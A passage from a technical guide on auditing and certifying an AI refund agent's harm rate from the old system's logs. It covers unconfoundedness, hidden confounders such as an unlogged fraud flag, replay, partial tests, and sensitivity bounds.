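| What the propensity test could miss | Errors confined to about 4% of requests or fewer, and differences that depend on unrecorded features (see unconfoundedness). |
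| Upper bound on harm | 1.89% from the log as supplied, 2.21% with the missing requests (both at 95% confidence), and 2.42% with the label allowance as well (90% confidence). Limit: 3%. |
| Breakdown value | The bound reaches 3% if the true propensity of the harmful refunds was 0.53 instead of 0.66. No allowance included for this. |

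## Unconfoundedness: why it usually stays assumed

The log entry for the refund agent includes a warning about differences that depend on unrecorded features, which none of its tests could detect. Unconfoundedness rules out such differences. It holds when, given the recorded context, the old system chose its action independently of anything else that affects harm. An auditor can verify this if the old system drew its actions at random and the log contains everything that influenced the draw. With most other logs, the condition stays assumed because a log that violates it can look the same as one that satisfies it.

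### Why the importance weights cannot reveal confounding

Jeunen and London consider recommender systems whose logs contain neither the propensities nor the context that the old system used. Analysts often estimate each action's propensity as its share of the log. The average importance weight is then 1 for any target policy, whether or not a hidden variable influenced the old system.

To see why, let $U$ be the hidden information and $\mu(a \mid u)$ the old system's true probability of action $a$ when $U = u$. In a long log, the share of records with action $a$ approaches

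$$\hat p(a) = \sum_u P(u)\,\mu(a \mid u).$$

The expected weight is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(A)}{\hat p(A)}\right] = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\hat p(a)} \sum_u P(u)\,\mu(a \mid u) = \sum_a \pi(a) = 1.$$

The inner sum is $\hat p(a)$ itself, so it cancels however strongly $U$ influences the action. In a finite log the result is exact as long as every action the target policy uses appears at least once. If action $a$ appears in $n_a$ of $n$ records, each of those records has weight $\pi(a)\,n/n_a$, and their weights sum to $n\,\pi(a)$. The same argument works inside any group of records with its own estimated propensities, so grouping the log by recorded features does not help.

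The mean-weight test therefore passes automatically, and other estimators do no better. Some analysts divide the estimate by the average weight to stabilise it, but this changes nothing here because the average is 1. A model trained to predict harm from the logged outcomes learns only from cases where the old system took the action.

In Jeunen and London's example, a system shows each user one of two items. The general item earns a reward of 0.7 from every user. The niche item earns 1 from niche users, who are at most half of the population, and 0 from everyone else. Always showing the general item is therefore better than always showing the niche item, which earns at most 0.5 on average. The old system has data on which users are niche and shows each user the item that suits them, except for a small share of mistakes. The log does not record which users are niche.

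Suppose 40% of users are niche and the old system makes a mistake 10% of the time. The niche item then appears in 42% of records ($0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1$), and niche users account for 36 of those 42 percentage points. The weighted estimate for always showing the niche item is 0.36/0.42, or 0.86, but the true value is 0.4. The estimate for the general item is correct at 0.7, so the ranking flips. With this mix of users, the ranking stays wrong until the old system makes mistakes more than about 22% of the time. This error does not come from sampling. Jeunen and London simulated two million records and found that the ranking was correct only when the old system's choices were close enough to random.

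A more skilful old system thus produces a more misleading log. For a new agent that always takes action $a$, the weighted estimate misses the true value by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu(a \mid U),\, Y(a)\big)}{\hat p(a)}.$$

If the old system avoided an action where it would have done harm, the covariance is negative and the estimated harm rate is too low. This is a serious problem for safety certificates, because people build these systems to avoid harmful actions.

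### The flag missing from the refund log

The refund log has this problem. Operators steered the old system, and their screens showed a fraud flag from an outside screening service. Neither the log nor the account database stored the flag. It appeared on 30% of requests in each of the auditor's 200 groups.

| | No flag | Flag | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
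| Chance of automatic approval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Automatic approvals in the log | 6,300 | 300 | 6,600 |
| Harm rate under automatic approval | 1% | 15% | 5.2% |
| Harmful refunds in the log | 63 | 45 | 108 |
| Harmful refunds if the new agent approves everything | 70 | 450 | 520 |

The overall approval rate is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, which is the propensity the operator supplied. The 108 harmful refunds again give an estimate of 1.64%. But the new agent would approve flagged and unflagged requests alike, so its true harm rate is $0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 15\% = 5.2\%$, above the 3% limit. The estimate is too low because the 300 flagged approvals, weighted at 1.52 each, represent only 455 requests, but 3,000 requests were flagged.

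All the earlier checks passed, mostly correctly. The bank statements matched, and the 1,500 labels were right. Even the propensity of 0.66 was correct given the *recorded* context, because 66% of requests in every group received automatic approval. The effective sample size was 6,600, the average weight was 1 and the group test found nothing. After the allowances for missing records and wrong labels, the upper bound was 2.42%, less than half the true rate. According to the log entry, the bound would reach 3% if the true propensity of the harmful refunds was 0.53, but their effective propensity was 108/520, or 0.21.

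If the log had contained the flag, the diagnostics would have looked worse, with a largest weight of 10 and an effective sample size of about 2,650. But the answer would have been right, with an estimate of 5.2% and an upper bound of 6.3%.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general form of this problem, in which the past agent may have acted on information missing from the log, while the new policy must choose from the recorded context alone. It adds that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. In the refund case, recording the flag would have been cheap, and an auditor watching an operator work would have noticed it within minutes. Auditors should therefore ask to see the old system running, with everything its operators saw, before the company retires it. If the screening service still has its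 flags, the auditor can add them to the log and compute the correct bound. If it doesn't, an auditor who learns of the flag knows the condition is false and cannot sign.

### When the design of the old system settles it

As Taufiq notes, a randomised trial guarantees unconfoundedness by design. An agent's log can have the same property without anyone having planned a trial.

Suppose a program computed each action as $A = g(X, \xi)$, where $X$ is the recorded context and $\xi$ is a random number drawn independently of the case. Given $X$, only $\xi$ can change the action, and $\xi$ carries no information about the outcomes $Y(a)$, so $\{Y(a)\}_a \perp A \mid X$. The auditor can therefore establish unconfoundedness by checking that the log contains the agent's entire input and that the random number was independent of the case.

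Replaying the random draws tests whether hidden information changed the logged actions. Suppose the operator claims that the refund system drew a number between 0 and 1 for each request and approved if it was below 0.66, but the cut-off was actually 0.9 without the flag and 0.1 with it. An auditor with the code and the stored seeds would find that the replayed action differed from the logged one whenever the number fell between 0.66 and 0.9 without a flag, or between 0.1 and 0.66 with one. On average, that is 3,360 of the 10,000 requests. If every replayed action matches, no hidden information changed any action in the log.

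The auditor checks the random number by reading the code that produces the seed. If the seed is computed from the customer's account number, for example, that customer gets the same draw every time. A fraudster who got one automatic refund could then get another by reusing the account, so approvals and fraud would be correlated even though the program looks random.

A system that always takes the same action in a given context also satisfies unconfoundedness if the log records its entire input, because that input fully determines the action. But it fails overlap wherever the new agent would act differently, so both conditions can hold for such an agent only if the system is randomised.

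A language model sampled at a temperature above zero nearly fits this design, since its output depends on its input text and the server's random draws. If the operator stored the input, the draws and the sampling settings, unconfoundedness could be verified for the replayed records. Such logs are not yet standard. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier replay and weighting methods use randomised logging, which their own agent logs lack.

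### What breaks the design in agent logs

If a human operator can override the system, a random draw no longer determines the action. The auditor can allow for overrides if the log marks them and keeps the original draw. Suppose the refund system had approved refunds at random with probability 0.66, and operators had then stopped 50 approvals that looked suspicious. The auditor can count each of the 50 as a harmful automatic refund, which raises the estimate from 1.64% to 2.39% and the upper bound from 1.89% to 2.70%. If the log doesn't mark overrides, the auditor can't make this allowance.

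Many deployments use a router, a program that decides which model handles each request. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a router that sends harder prompts to larger models, which makes the larger models look worse than they are. The auditor should treat the router and the models as one logging policy and ask for the router's inputs and probabilities. Without them, the auditor would have to assume that the prompt and the logged context explain the router's choices, which the survey lists as an open question.

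When users choose the model, nobody can replay their decisions. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a reader who prefers concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. With coding assistants, the difficulty of a codebase can affect both which assistant a developer calls and whether its patch works. A comparison of logged scores then reflects differences between users as well as between models.

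Some logs keep only a summary of a long conversation or its last few messages, although the agent read all of it. Anything the log omits becomes hidden information. If the old agent referred a request because the customer gave evasive answers, but the summary contains only "customer asked for a refund", the log has the same defect as one without the fraud flag.

**Records filtered after the fact.** Filtering a log can bias the estimates made from it even if the old system chose at random. Suppose a fraud team moves half of the harmful automatic refunds into its case files and deletes them from the log. The estimated harm rate would fall by half, to about 0.8%. Missing ratings can have a similar effect because, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* points out, annotators may skip difficult or long cases. Strictly speaking, deleted records are a failure of logging correctness,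 and the auditor can look for them by comparing the log with an outside list.

### What partial tests can add

If the design doesn't show whether unconfoundedness holds, the auditor can look for data beyond the log's contexts, actions and outcomes. With such data, several tests can detect some kinds of hidden confounding, but each relies on an assumption that the auditor has to defend separately.

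A **negative control outcome** is one that the action could not have caused but that the suspected hidden factor would influence. If it is related to the action, something other than the action's effect must connect them. A common choice is a placebo outcome from before the action. For example, *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* suggests checking whether patients already had the outcome before their treatment.

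For the refund agent, the auditor could use earlier fraud complaints against the same customers, as long as neither the log nor the operators' screens contained them. Suppose 10% of customers with a flag and 2% of the others had such a complaint. The complaint rate would then be 2.4% among approved requests and 8.4% among referred ones, a difference of about 12 standard errors, so the test would reveal the confounding.

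Now suppose the flag mostly reflected suspicious devices, which have little to do with earlier complaints, so that the rate of earlier complaints was 4.5% with the flag and 4% without. The approved and referred groups would differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference about 14% of the time. The new agent's true harm rate would still be 5.2%.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, say that a valid negative control must share the sources of bias of the variable it replaces. They recommend that researchers list the relevant unmeasured confounders before choosing a control. That is good advice but hard to follow in an audit, where the worry is a confounder nobody has thought of. They also recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

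*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) explains why even a well-powered null result does not prove unconfoundedness. Two biases may cancel out in the control, or a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the result of interest, as in the example with suspicious devices. A failed test is also ambiguous, because measurement error or selective records can produce the same association as confounding.

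**Instruments.** An instrument is something that changes the old system's action but has no other connection with harm. Suppose two shifts of operators each handled 5,000 refund requests. The lenient shift approved 95% of requests without a flag and 18% of those with one, while the strict shift approved 85% and 2%. If fraud was equally common in both shifts and there were no hidden confounding, both should have the same harm rate among approved requests. But the rate would be 2.1% in the lenient shift (74 of 3,595) and 1.1% in the strict one (34 of 3,005), a difference of about three standard errors.

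But the test can also miss the flag completely. If the lenient shift had approved 99% of one kind of request and 11% of the other, and the strict shift 81% and 9%, the harm rate among approvals would be 1.64% on both shifts. The average approval rates, the log and the true harm rate of 5.2% would not change.

The test can also raise a false alarm if fraudsters prefer to apply at night, when the lenient shift works. A negative control can partly check for this, since earlier fraud complaints should be equally common in both shifts if fraudsters have no such preference. *The Emergency-Care Consequences of Disrupted Prevention* (2025) uses such a check for an instrument that affected breast-cancer screening. It found no sign of another path from the instrument to the outcome, but states that the check does not rule out paths the chosen controls miss.

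*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* uses data from several places, such as hospitals or countries. For each place, it fits one model of how people choose actions and another of how outcomes arise. A hidden confounder affects both models, so their parameters tend to vary together across places. The test assumes that the parameters would otherwise vary independently, which is doubtful for refunds, because approval is probably stricter in countries with more fraud. The paper presents its method as a joint test of unconfoundedness and this independence, so a rejection doesn't show which assumption is false. In the paper's simulations, the test also raised false alarms when its models had the wrong form.

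**A randomised comparison.** *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) compares an estimate from a log with one from a randomised experiment. In the refund case, the company could automatically approve 200 randomly chosen requests, regardless of the flag. If the log's estimate of 1.64% were right, the chance of seven or more harmful refunds would be about 5%. At the true rate of 5.2%, it would be about 90%. This is the most convincing of the four tests, but it would cause about ten harmful refunds, and it assumes that the experiment's requests resemble those in the log. The paper takes agreement between the two estimates as a sign that there are no unmeasured confounders, which is too strong because two opposite biases could produce the same average and a small experiment can miss a large bias.

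| Test | Further assumption | Confounding that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control | The control shares the hidden causes of harm, and the action cannot affect it | A hidden factor with little influence on the control |
| Instrument | The instrument affects harm only through the action and is unrelated to other causes | A hidden factor that shifts approvals in the same proportion at every value of the instrument |
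| Several sites | Choices and outcomes vary independently between sites | Any hidden factor, if the sites do not differ in how common it is or in how they choose actions |
| Randomised comparison | The experiment and the log cover the same kind of cases | Biases that cancel out on average |

Passing any of these tests can raise unconfoundedness from "assumed" to "partially tested", and the certificate should then name the further assumption the test relies on. Passing cannot raise it to "verified", because each test misses some violations that would reverse the result. Passing a negative control or instrument test also does not provide an allowance. The auditor can calculate the smallest difference in earlier complaints that the test would probably have detected, but converting that difference into a harm rate requires knowing how strongly the hidden factor affects both earlier complaints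 and harm.

### A small experiment plus replay

A company willing to run an experiment can do more than test the log. Jin and Syrgkanis show that a small randomised experiment and a replay of the candidate models are together enough to determine how well each model would perform. The confounded log serves only to reduce the estimation error.

Their method separates what a model would produce from how good that output is. Let $X$ be the context, $A$ the model, $M$ the output, $Y$ the outcome and $U$ the user's hidden characteristics. The experiment assigns models to users at random, which gives a fair average outcome for each output:

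$$r^*(x, m) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X = x,\, M = m\,] \quad \text{in the experiment.}$$

The analyst then runs each candidate model on the stored contexts and averages this score over the outputs. For model $a$ in context $x$, the value is

$$q(x, a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{replay of } a \text{ on } x}\big[\, r^*(x, M) \,\big].$$

The same average from the log would be skewed because people who received concise summaries had mostly chosen a concise model, so their ratings are not those of an average reader. In the experiment, users' tastes did not influence the choice of model. The method also requires that the model affect the outcome only through its output, and it relies on five named assumptions.

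| Assumption | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| The experiment chose models at random. | Yes, from the code and the seeds. |
| The replay produces outputs as the deployed model would, and the experiment could have produced them too. | Partly, by comparing replayed outputs with logged ones. |
| Everyone measures the same outcome, and the same output for the same user leads to it equally often in the log, in the experiment and after deployment. | Partly. The definition of the outcome is checkable, but later behaviour is not. |
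| Given the context and the model, the user's hidden characteristics do not affect the output. | Yes for a single response, if the log holds the model's entire input. |
| The experiment's contexts come from the population that the claim is about. | Partly, for recorded features. |

In the refund case, the new agent gives the same output every time, so the experiment alone would supply the harm rate and replay adds nothing. Replay is more useful for agents that write text or choose among many actions, because one experiment can then be used to evaluate several candidates whose outputs it covers.

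Jin and Syrgkanis tried six ways of combining logged and experimental data on news summaries written by 20 systems. They measured regret, the average loss from not picking the best system for each article. With 2,000 log records and only 20 experimental ones, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 experimental records, the log no longer helped, and the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

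These results are limited evidence for certificates. The summaries were real, but the authors simulated both the experiment and the users' biased choices. In the setting with 20 experimental records, the confounded log alone matched the best method, so hidden confounding did little damage there. A certificate also needs an accurate estimate of a system's performance, as well as a good choice of system. When the authors estimated each system's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.02 at best. An error of that size in a harm rate would be two percentage points, which is too large for a 3% limit.

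The most restrictive assumption is that hidden characteristics do not affect the output. It limits the method to single-round generation, in which a model receives one input and returns one output. In a conversation, a fraudster and an honest customer may send the same first message but answer the agent's questions differently, so the agent's later outputs depend on which of them it is talking to. Replaying the new agent would also require replies to questions the old agent never asked. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that their assumption generally fails in repeated or adaptive interactions.

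Replay has a similar problem in agents that act over several steps, even without a hidden user. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examines switching between language models in the middle of an agent's run. The new model's actions lead to different situations from those in the log, which simple replay doesn't account for. The paper doesn't dispute replay for choosing between models on single-turn queries, but concludes that it doesn't transfer to agents.

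This excludes most deployed agents, which talk with users or act on live services. An agent that works alone on a stored task may still qualify if the auditor treats the whole run as one output. The second benchmark in Jin and Syrgkanis treats coding agents this way, using one finished patch per agent for each software problem. A company whose refund agent holds a conversation first would have to run the agent in a randomised experiment.

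### The unconfoundedness entry

Suppose the company has retired the old system, has kept no seeds and will not run an experiment. The auditor does not know about the flag, so the entry for the refund agent could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given the recorded context, nothing else that affects harm influenced which requests the old system approved automatically. |
| Level | Assumed (untestable from this log). |
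| Evidence from design | None. Operators could influence decisions, and no record of random draws exists. |
| Statement by the company | Its head of refunds stated that operators saw only the logged fields. The auditor could not check this, because the old screens no longer exist. |
| Partial tests | None run. The company could still compare earlier fraud complaints among approved and referred customers. |
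| Allowance | None. The bound of 2.42% holds only if this condition is true. |

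## Sensitivity results to print beside the bound

The refund auditor cannot test for a hidden factor, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to raise the harm bound above 3%. The results belong beside the bound because it is otherwise calculated on the assumption that no such factor exists.

### The marginal sensitivity model

The calculation needs a measure of how strong hidden confounding is. A common choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Among requests with the same recorded context, let $e$ be the recorded propensity of automatic approval, and let $\mu(u)$ be the true chance of approval for a request with hidden information $u$. The model limits how far apart their odds may be:

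$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(u)/(1-\mu(u))}{e/(1-e)} \;\le\; \Lambda .$$

The odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of referral, so a request with a propensity of 0.66 has odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. If Λ is 1, the hidden information makes no difference to the old system's choices, and unconfoundedness holds. If Λ is 2, the hidden information can move this request's chance of approval anywhere between 49% and 80%, and if Λ is 3, anywhere between 39% and 85%.

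The model restricts only how the old system chose. It does not limit how closely the hidden information is related to harm, so in the worst case that information predicts harm perfectly.

To get a bound on harm, start with the weight that an approved request should have had. With the hidden information in hand, the auditor would use $1/\mu(u)$, and the model limits how large that can be:

$$\frac{1}{\mu(u)} = 1 + \frac{1-\mu(u)}{\mu(u)} \;\le\; 1 + \Lambda\,\frac{1-e}{e} = \frac{1}{e}\,\big(e + \Lambda(1-e)\big).$$

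Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, use the same limit. The ordinary weight is $1/e$, so in the worst case every harmful approval counts $e + \Lambda(1-e)$ times as much as before. Let $p$ be the harm rate among automatic approvals. This is also the ordinary estimate for an agent that approves everything, so

$$V(\pi) \;\le\; p\,\big(e + \Lambda(1-e)\big).$$

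The formula can also be read without odds. The old system approved a share $e$ of the requests, and the log contains their harm rate, $p$. It referred the remaining $1-e$, and the bound allows those requests to be up to Λ times as harmful as the approved ones. An auditor can therefore ask the company how much worse the referred requests could have been, which is easier to answer than a question about odds.

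Replacing $p$ with its 95% upper bound of 1.89% gives the figures to print. They all follow from this one bound, so the 95% confidence level applies to the whole table jointly.

| Λ | Lowest chance of approval the model allows | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 1.89% |
| 2 | 49% | 2.54% |
| 3 | 39% | 3.18% |

The breakdown value is the Λ at which the bound reaches the limit. Solving for it with the unrounded bound of 1.894% gives

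$$\Lambda = \frac{3/1.894 - 0.66}{0.34} \approx 2.72 .$$

Namkoong and colleagues call this value the design sensitivity and consider it one of the most interpretable ways to describe robustness to confounding.

The true harm rate in the refund case is 5.2%, because of the fraud flag that nobody logged. Starting from the point estimate of 1.64%, the formula reaches 5.2% only when Λ is about 7.4, which is the actual ratio of the harm rate for referred requests (12.1%) to the rate for approved ones (1.64%). The table shows that moderate confounding is enough to break the limit, but it does not include the true rate.

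Ek and colleagues point out that Λ also covers mistakes in the recorded propensity, because the model compares the recorded odds with the true odds, whatever causes the difference. The refund agent's log entry contains a breakdown value for such mistakes, a true propensity of 0.53 for the harmful refunds. This equals 1.7 on the Λ scale, so the certificate should not present these two figures as separate safety margins.

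### All the allowances at once

The breakdown value of 2.72 holds only if the rest of the certificate is right. But the refund agent may pay up to 0.5% of refunds by instant transfer, which the old log doesn't cover, and 20 requests are missing from the log. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that gaps in coverage and confounding need different remedies. On a certificate, however, both reduce the same margin between the bound and the limit.

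Let $\bar p$ be the upper bound on the harm rate among approvals after any correction for missing records and wrong labels, and let $u$ be the allowance for actions without support. The joint bound is

$$\bar p\,\big(e + \Lambda(1-e)\big) + u .$$

The table adds the allowances from left to right. Its last column has 90% confidence, because the label check can fail too.

| Λ | Log as supplied | With instant transfers | Also with 20 missing records | Also with wrong labels (90%) |
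|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89% | 2.39% | 2.71% | 2.92% |
| 1.5 | 2.22% | 2.72% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| 2 | 2.54% | 3.04% | 3.47% | 3.75% |
| 3 | 3.18% | 3.68% | 4.22% | 4.57% |
| Breakdown value | 2.72 | 1.94 | 1.38 | 1.09 |

An analysis that varies one condition at a time would miss this combined effect. A Λ of 1.5, the 20 missing records and the 0.5% of transfers each leave the bound at 2.4% or less on their own, but together they raise it to 3.09%. A certificate based on the one-at-a-time analysis could truthfully state that the result holds at a Λ of 2.7, or with 70 missing harmful refunds, or with an unsupported share of 1.1%, and a reader would probably conclude that it has a comfortable margin.

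Adding up the separate increases gives 3.03%, which is also slightly wrong because it leaves out an interaction. The missing refunds count as harmful approvals, so hidden confounding multiplies their weight too. The difference is small here, but it grows with Λ and the number of missing records.

The joint result also shows the operator which repair would help most. With every allowance included, the breakdown value is 1.09. Removing the instant-transfer tool would raise it to about 1.7. Finding the 20 missing requests and establishing that they were harmless would raise it to about 1.6, and re-investigating every label without finding an error would raise it to about 1.4. No repair of this kind would bring it close to 7.4.

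### Runs of many steps

Hidden confounding is far more damaging when an agent acts many times. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, extends the model to several periods by giving each step its own limit. If $e_t$ is the recorded propensity of the target's action at step $t$, the weight of a run can be too small by a factor of up to

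$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(e_t + \Lambda_t(1-e_t)\big) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\Lambda_t .$$

With a Λ of 1.2 at each of 20 steps, the right-hand side is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. The product approaches this ceiling only if the old system hardly ever took the target's actions. If it took them with probability 0.7 at each step, the product is 3.2, and with probability 0.9 it is 1.5.

The breakdown value depends on how many decisions are open to confounding. Suppose an auditor has an upper bound of 1.89% from a log of 20-step runs in which the old system took the target's action with probability 0.9 at each step. The breakdown value is 6.8 if one decision is open to confounding, but only 1.23 per step if all 20 are. A certificate for a long run must therefore print the number of steps that Λ applies to.

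Namkoong and colleagues give a small example of how the error builds up. A hidden fair coin flip alone determines the outcome, and heads gives the good one. At every step, the old system is slightly more likely to take one action if the coin came up heads and the other if it came up tails. The actions have no effect, so any agent would get the good outcome half the time. But runs that took the "heads" action at every step mostly come from heads. With the paper's measure of confounding set at 1.2 and 20 steps, about 86% of these runs have the good outcome. An estimate from the log would therefore give that rate for an agent that always takes the "heads" action, however large the log.

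Their measure comes from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum and compares the odds of an action under two hidden values. Tan's Λ instead compares the odds under each hidden value with the odds at the recorded average. For the refund flag, the odds of approval were 9 without it and 1/9 with it, so Rosenbaum's measure is 81. Tan's Λ for the same flag is 17.5. A certificate that printed "robust up to 5" without naming the model would be ambiguous.

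### Confounding in one decision

Often a hidden factor directly affects only one decision. In Namkoong and colleagues' examples, a person screens new clients for fraud and a system then works from logged data, or a doctor makes a first judgement and the staff then follow a protocol. An agent deployment has this structure if a human decides which cases the agent gets and a program with fully recorded inputs makes every later decision. The auditor can check the condition on the program with the methods for verifying unconfoundedness by design.

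Namkoong and colleagues derived worst-case bounds for this situation and tested them on simulated patients with sepsis, comparing immediate antibiotics with withholding them at first. Each patient had five treatment decisions, and only the first was confounded. The data were generated with a confounding level of 5 on Rosenbaum's scale, and the bounds still supported immediate antibiotics up to a level of 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides the whole weighted outcome by the confounding level, no longer supported that conclusion at 1.75.

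An auditor might first write down a cruder bound, which in the refund case would multiply the entire 1.89% by Λ. At a Λ of 2, this gives 3.8% instead of 2.54%. The cruder bound is looser than necessary because the harm rate of the approved requests is in the log and no hidden factor can change it.

The restriction to one confounded decision needs its own justification. Namkoong and colleagues describe robustness under this restriction as necessary but not sufficient when several decisions are confounded. They left the case of two to five confounded decisions open because the optimisation becomes much harder. They also found that poor overlap was already a problem beyond about ten steps.

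*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) limits how long a hidden factor lasts instead of how strong it is. Each factor may affect only one action and the next recorded state, as with a brief flare-up of symptoms that a doctor notices but does not write down. The method needs no Λ. For each state and action, it keeps what the log shows about cases where the old system took the action, allows any possible outcome for the rest, and works backwards from the last step to find the worst overall result. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that no tighter bound is valid under their assumptions.

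The method gives a wide bound. For the single refund decision, it would count all 3,400 referred requests as harmful and give a bound of 35%. Over 20 steps with a match probability of 0.9, the bound would be at least 88% if irreversible harm were possible at every step. The assumption is also doubtful for agents that talk to customers, because a fraudster's intentions last for the whole conversation. The paper treats the distribution of the logged data as known, so an auditor would have to add a margin for sampling error.

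### What the newer bounds changed

A bound is sharp if no smaller one is valid under the same assumptions. The formula $p(e + \Lambda(1-e))$ is not always sharp, because it ignores a constraint. If the referred requests can be at most Λ times as harmful as the approved ones, the same model also keeps their *harmless* share from falling below 1/Λ of the harmless share among the approved. Including both limits gives

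$$V(\pi) \;\le\; e\,p + (1-e)\,\min\Big\{\Lambda p,\;\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{\Lambda}\Big\}.$$

The second expression is smaller only when $p$ is above $1/(\Lambda+1)$, which is 25% at a Λ of 3. With a harm rate of 40% among approvals, the simple formula gives 67% at that Λ and the sharp one gives 54%. For the refund agent, whose harm rate is below 2%, the two formulas give the same result.

Recent work has extended such bounds to harder problems. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed formula for the sharp bound on a policy's value with any finite number of actions, and an estimator with the lowest possible variance in large samples. It is meant to replace a method that searched numerically for the worst case, which was unstable, and whose bounds were not sharp. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin,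 Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives closed formulas for two actions and an estimator that works with propensities from flexible machine-learning models.

Both papers are mainly about choosing a good policy. In data from a study of a US job-training programme, Jin and colleagues found that a method that ignores hidden confounding recommends training for nearly everyone, while theirs becomes more selective as Λ grows. For a certificate, the papers offer tighter bounds when the outcome is common or is a score, and more reliable estimates when propensities vary a lot between contexts. Both still require a choice of Λ.

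### Choosing a plausible range for Λ

The certificate needs to give a plausible range for Λ and a reason for it, because a breakdown value of 1.38 is reassuring if hidden factors could plausibly reach only 1.1 but alarming if they could reach 5. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, describe their version of the parameter as "unknowable", which seems right. There are three ways to make an informed guess, though none is very good.

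**Subject knowledge.** Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who made the logged decisions, such as doctors. The refund auditor could ask the company's fraud team how much more harmful the referred requests were than the approved ones. Reviewers' decisions on the referred requests would be good evidence if the support desk had recorded why it turned requests down. Suppose it didn't, and the team answers from memory that the referred requests were two to three times as harmful.

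The answer was too low, since the real figure was 7.4. People may not remember, and a company that wants its certificate has a reason to guess low. The question is still worth asking because it exposes implausible claims. Referrals are meant to catch fraud, so if the referred requests were no more than 1.38 times as harmful as the approved ones, the old system would have been sending a third of its requests to humans for very little benefit. A ratio that low would be plausible if the system really did refer requests at random, as the propensity of 0.66 implies, but the auditor cannot verify that.

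**Comparison with recorded variables.** The auditor can leave one recorded variable out of the propensity model, as though it were hidden, and measure how much the odds change. Ek and Zachariah did this with age, income and education and found that the odds changed by a factor of at most 2. They conclude that a range of 1.5 to 2 is credible if any unmeasured factor is weaker than the ones they left out. They studied the odds of belonging to the target population rather than to a trial, but Jin and colleagues use the same method for the odds of receiving a treatment.

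This comparison assumes that the hidden factor resembles the recorded ones, which may not be true and isn't in the refund case. The approval rate was 66% in every group, so leaving out refund size, country or account age changes nothing apart from chance variation. The comparison would give a Λ of about 1, although the unlogged flag had a Λ of 17.5. An auditor should be suspicious of such a result, because if operators steered the decisions and no recorded variable predicts them, the operators were either guessing or using information that wasn't recorded.

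**Reference bounds from an experiment.** The job-training study chose at random who was eligible for training, so Jin and colleagues also had bounds on the programme's effect that did not depend on Λ. They picked the smallest Λ at which the lower bound from the sensitivity model was no higher than the lower bound from the experiment.

This is the best of the three methods because the hidden factor itself influences the answer, but it is imprecise. Suppose the refund company ran the randomised comparison described earlier, and 10 of its 200 approvals were harmful. The 95% interval for the harm rate would run from 2.4% to 9.0%, and the corresponding values of Λ from about 2.4 to 14. If the experiment covered the same kind of requests as the certificate, the auditor could use its harm rate directly and would hardly need Λ. The method is most useful when the experiment covers only some of the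 cases, such as one country, but the auditor then has to assume that confounding is no stronger elsewhere.

### Fixing the range before the result

The auditor should write down the plausible range, the reason for it and the date before calculating any harm bound. Someone who has already seen a joint breakdown value of 1.38 will find it easy to argue that 1.3 is the largest plausible value. The auditor can ask the fraud team and compare recorded variables before anyone looks at the harm labels, because the first requires no calculation and the second uses only contexts and actions.

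Tan likewise describes varying the sensitivity parameters over a range of pre-specified values. Ek and colleagues instead recommend running the analysis from 1 up to the largest value at which the result is still informative. That is a sensible rule for how far to draw the curve, but it does not give a plausible range, because the upper end depends on the result. A certificate can extend the curve to any value, provided it marks the range the auditor chose in advance. If new information later justifies a different range, the certificate should print both ranges.

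A small Λ always gives a narrow range of policy values, so a narrow range is not evidence that the analysis considered large enough values of Λ. At a Λ of 1.1, the refund estimate could lie only between 1.59% and 1.69%, but the true rate is 5.2%. Steier suggests that an evaluation is trustworthy when the sensitivity analysis gives a narrow range, but a certificate depends on whether the upper end stays below the limit for every plausible Λ. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar rule for clinical decisions, of acting only when the worst-case benefit exceeds a threshold.

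### Guarantees with a violation built in

Some methods allow for the violation in the guarantee from the start. The signer declares a Λ, and the guarantee holds for every hidden factor up to that strength. Ek and colleagues give such a guarantee for the next individual case, whereas the certificates described so far bound an average. For a chosen probability α, they calculate a limit that the next case's loss will exceed with probability at most α.

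The method splits the log in two and uses one half to calculate a cap on the weight the new case might have. In the other half, it gives losses above a candidate limit the largest weights Λ allows and losses below it the smallest. It then picks the lowest limit with enough weight below it. The guarantee holds at any sample size without a normal approximation.

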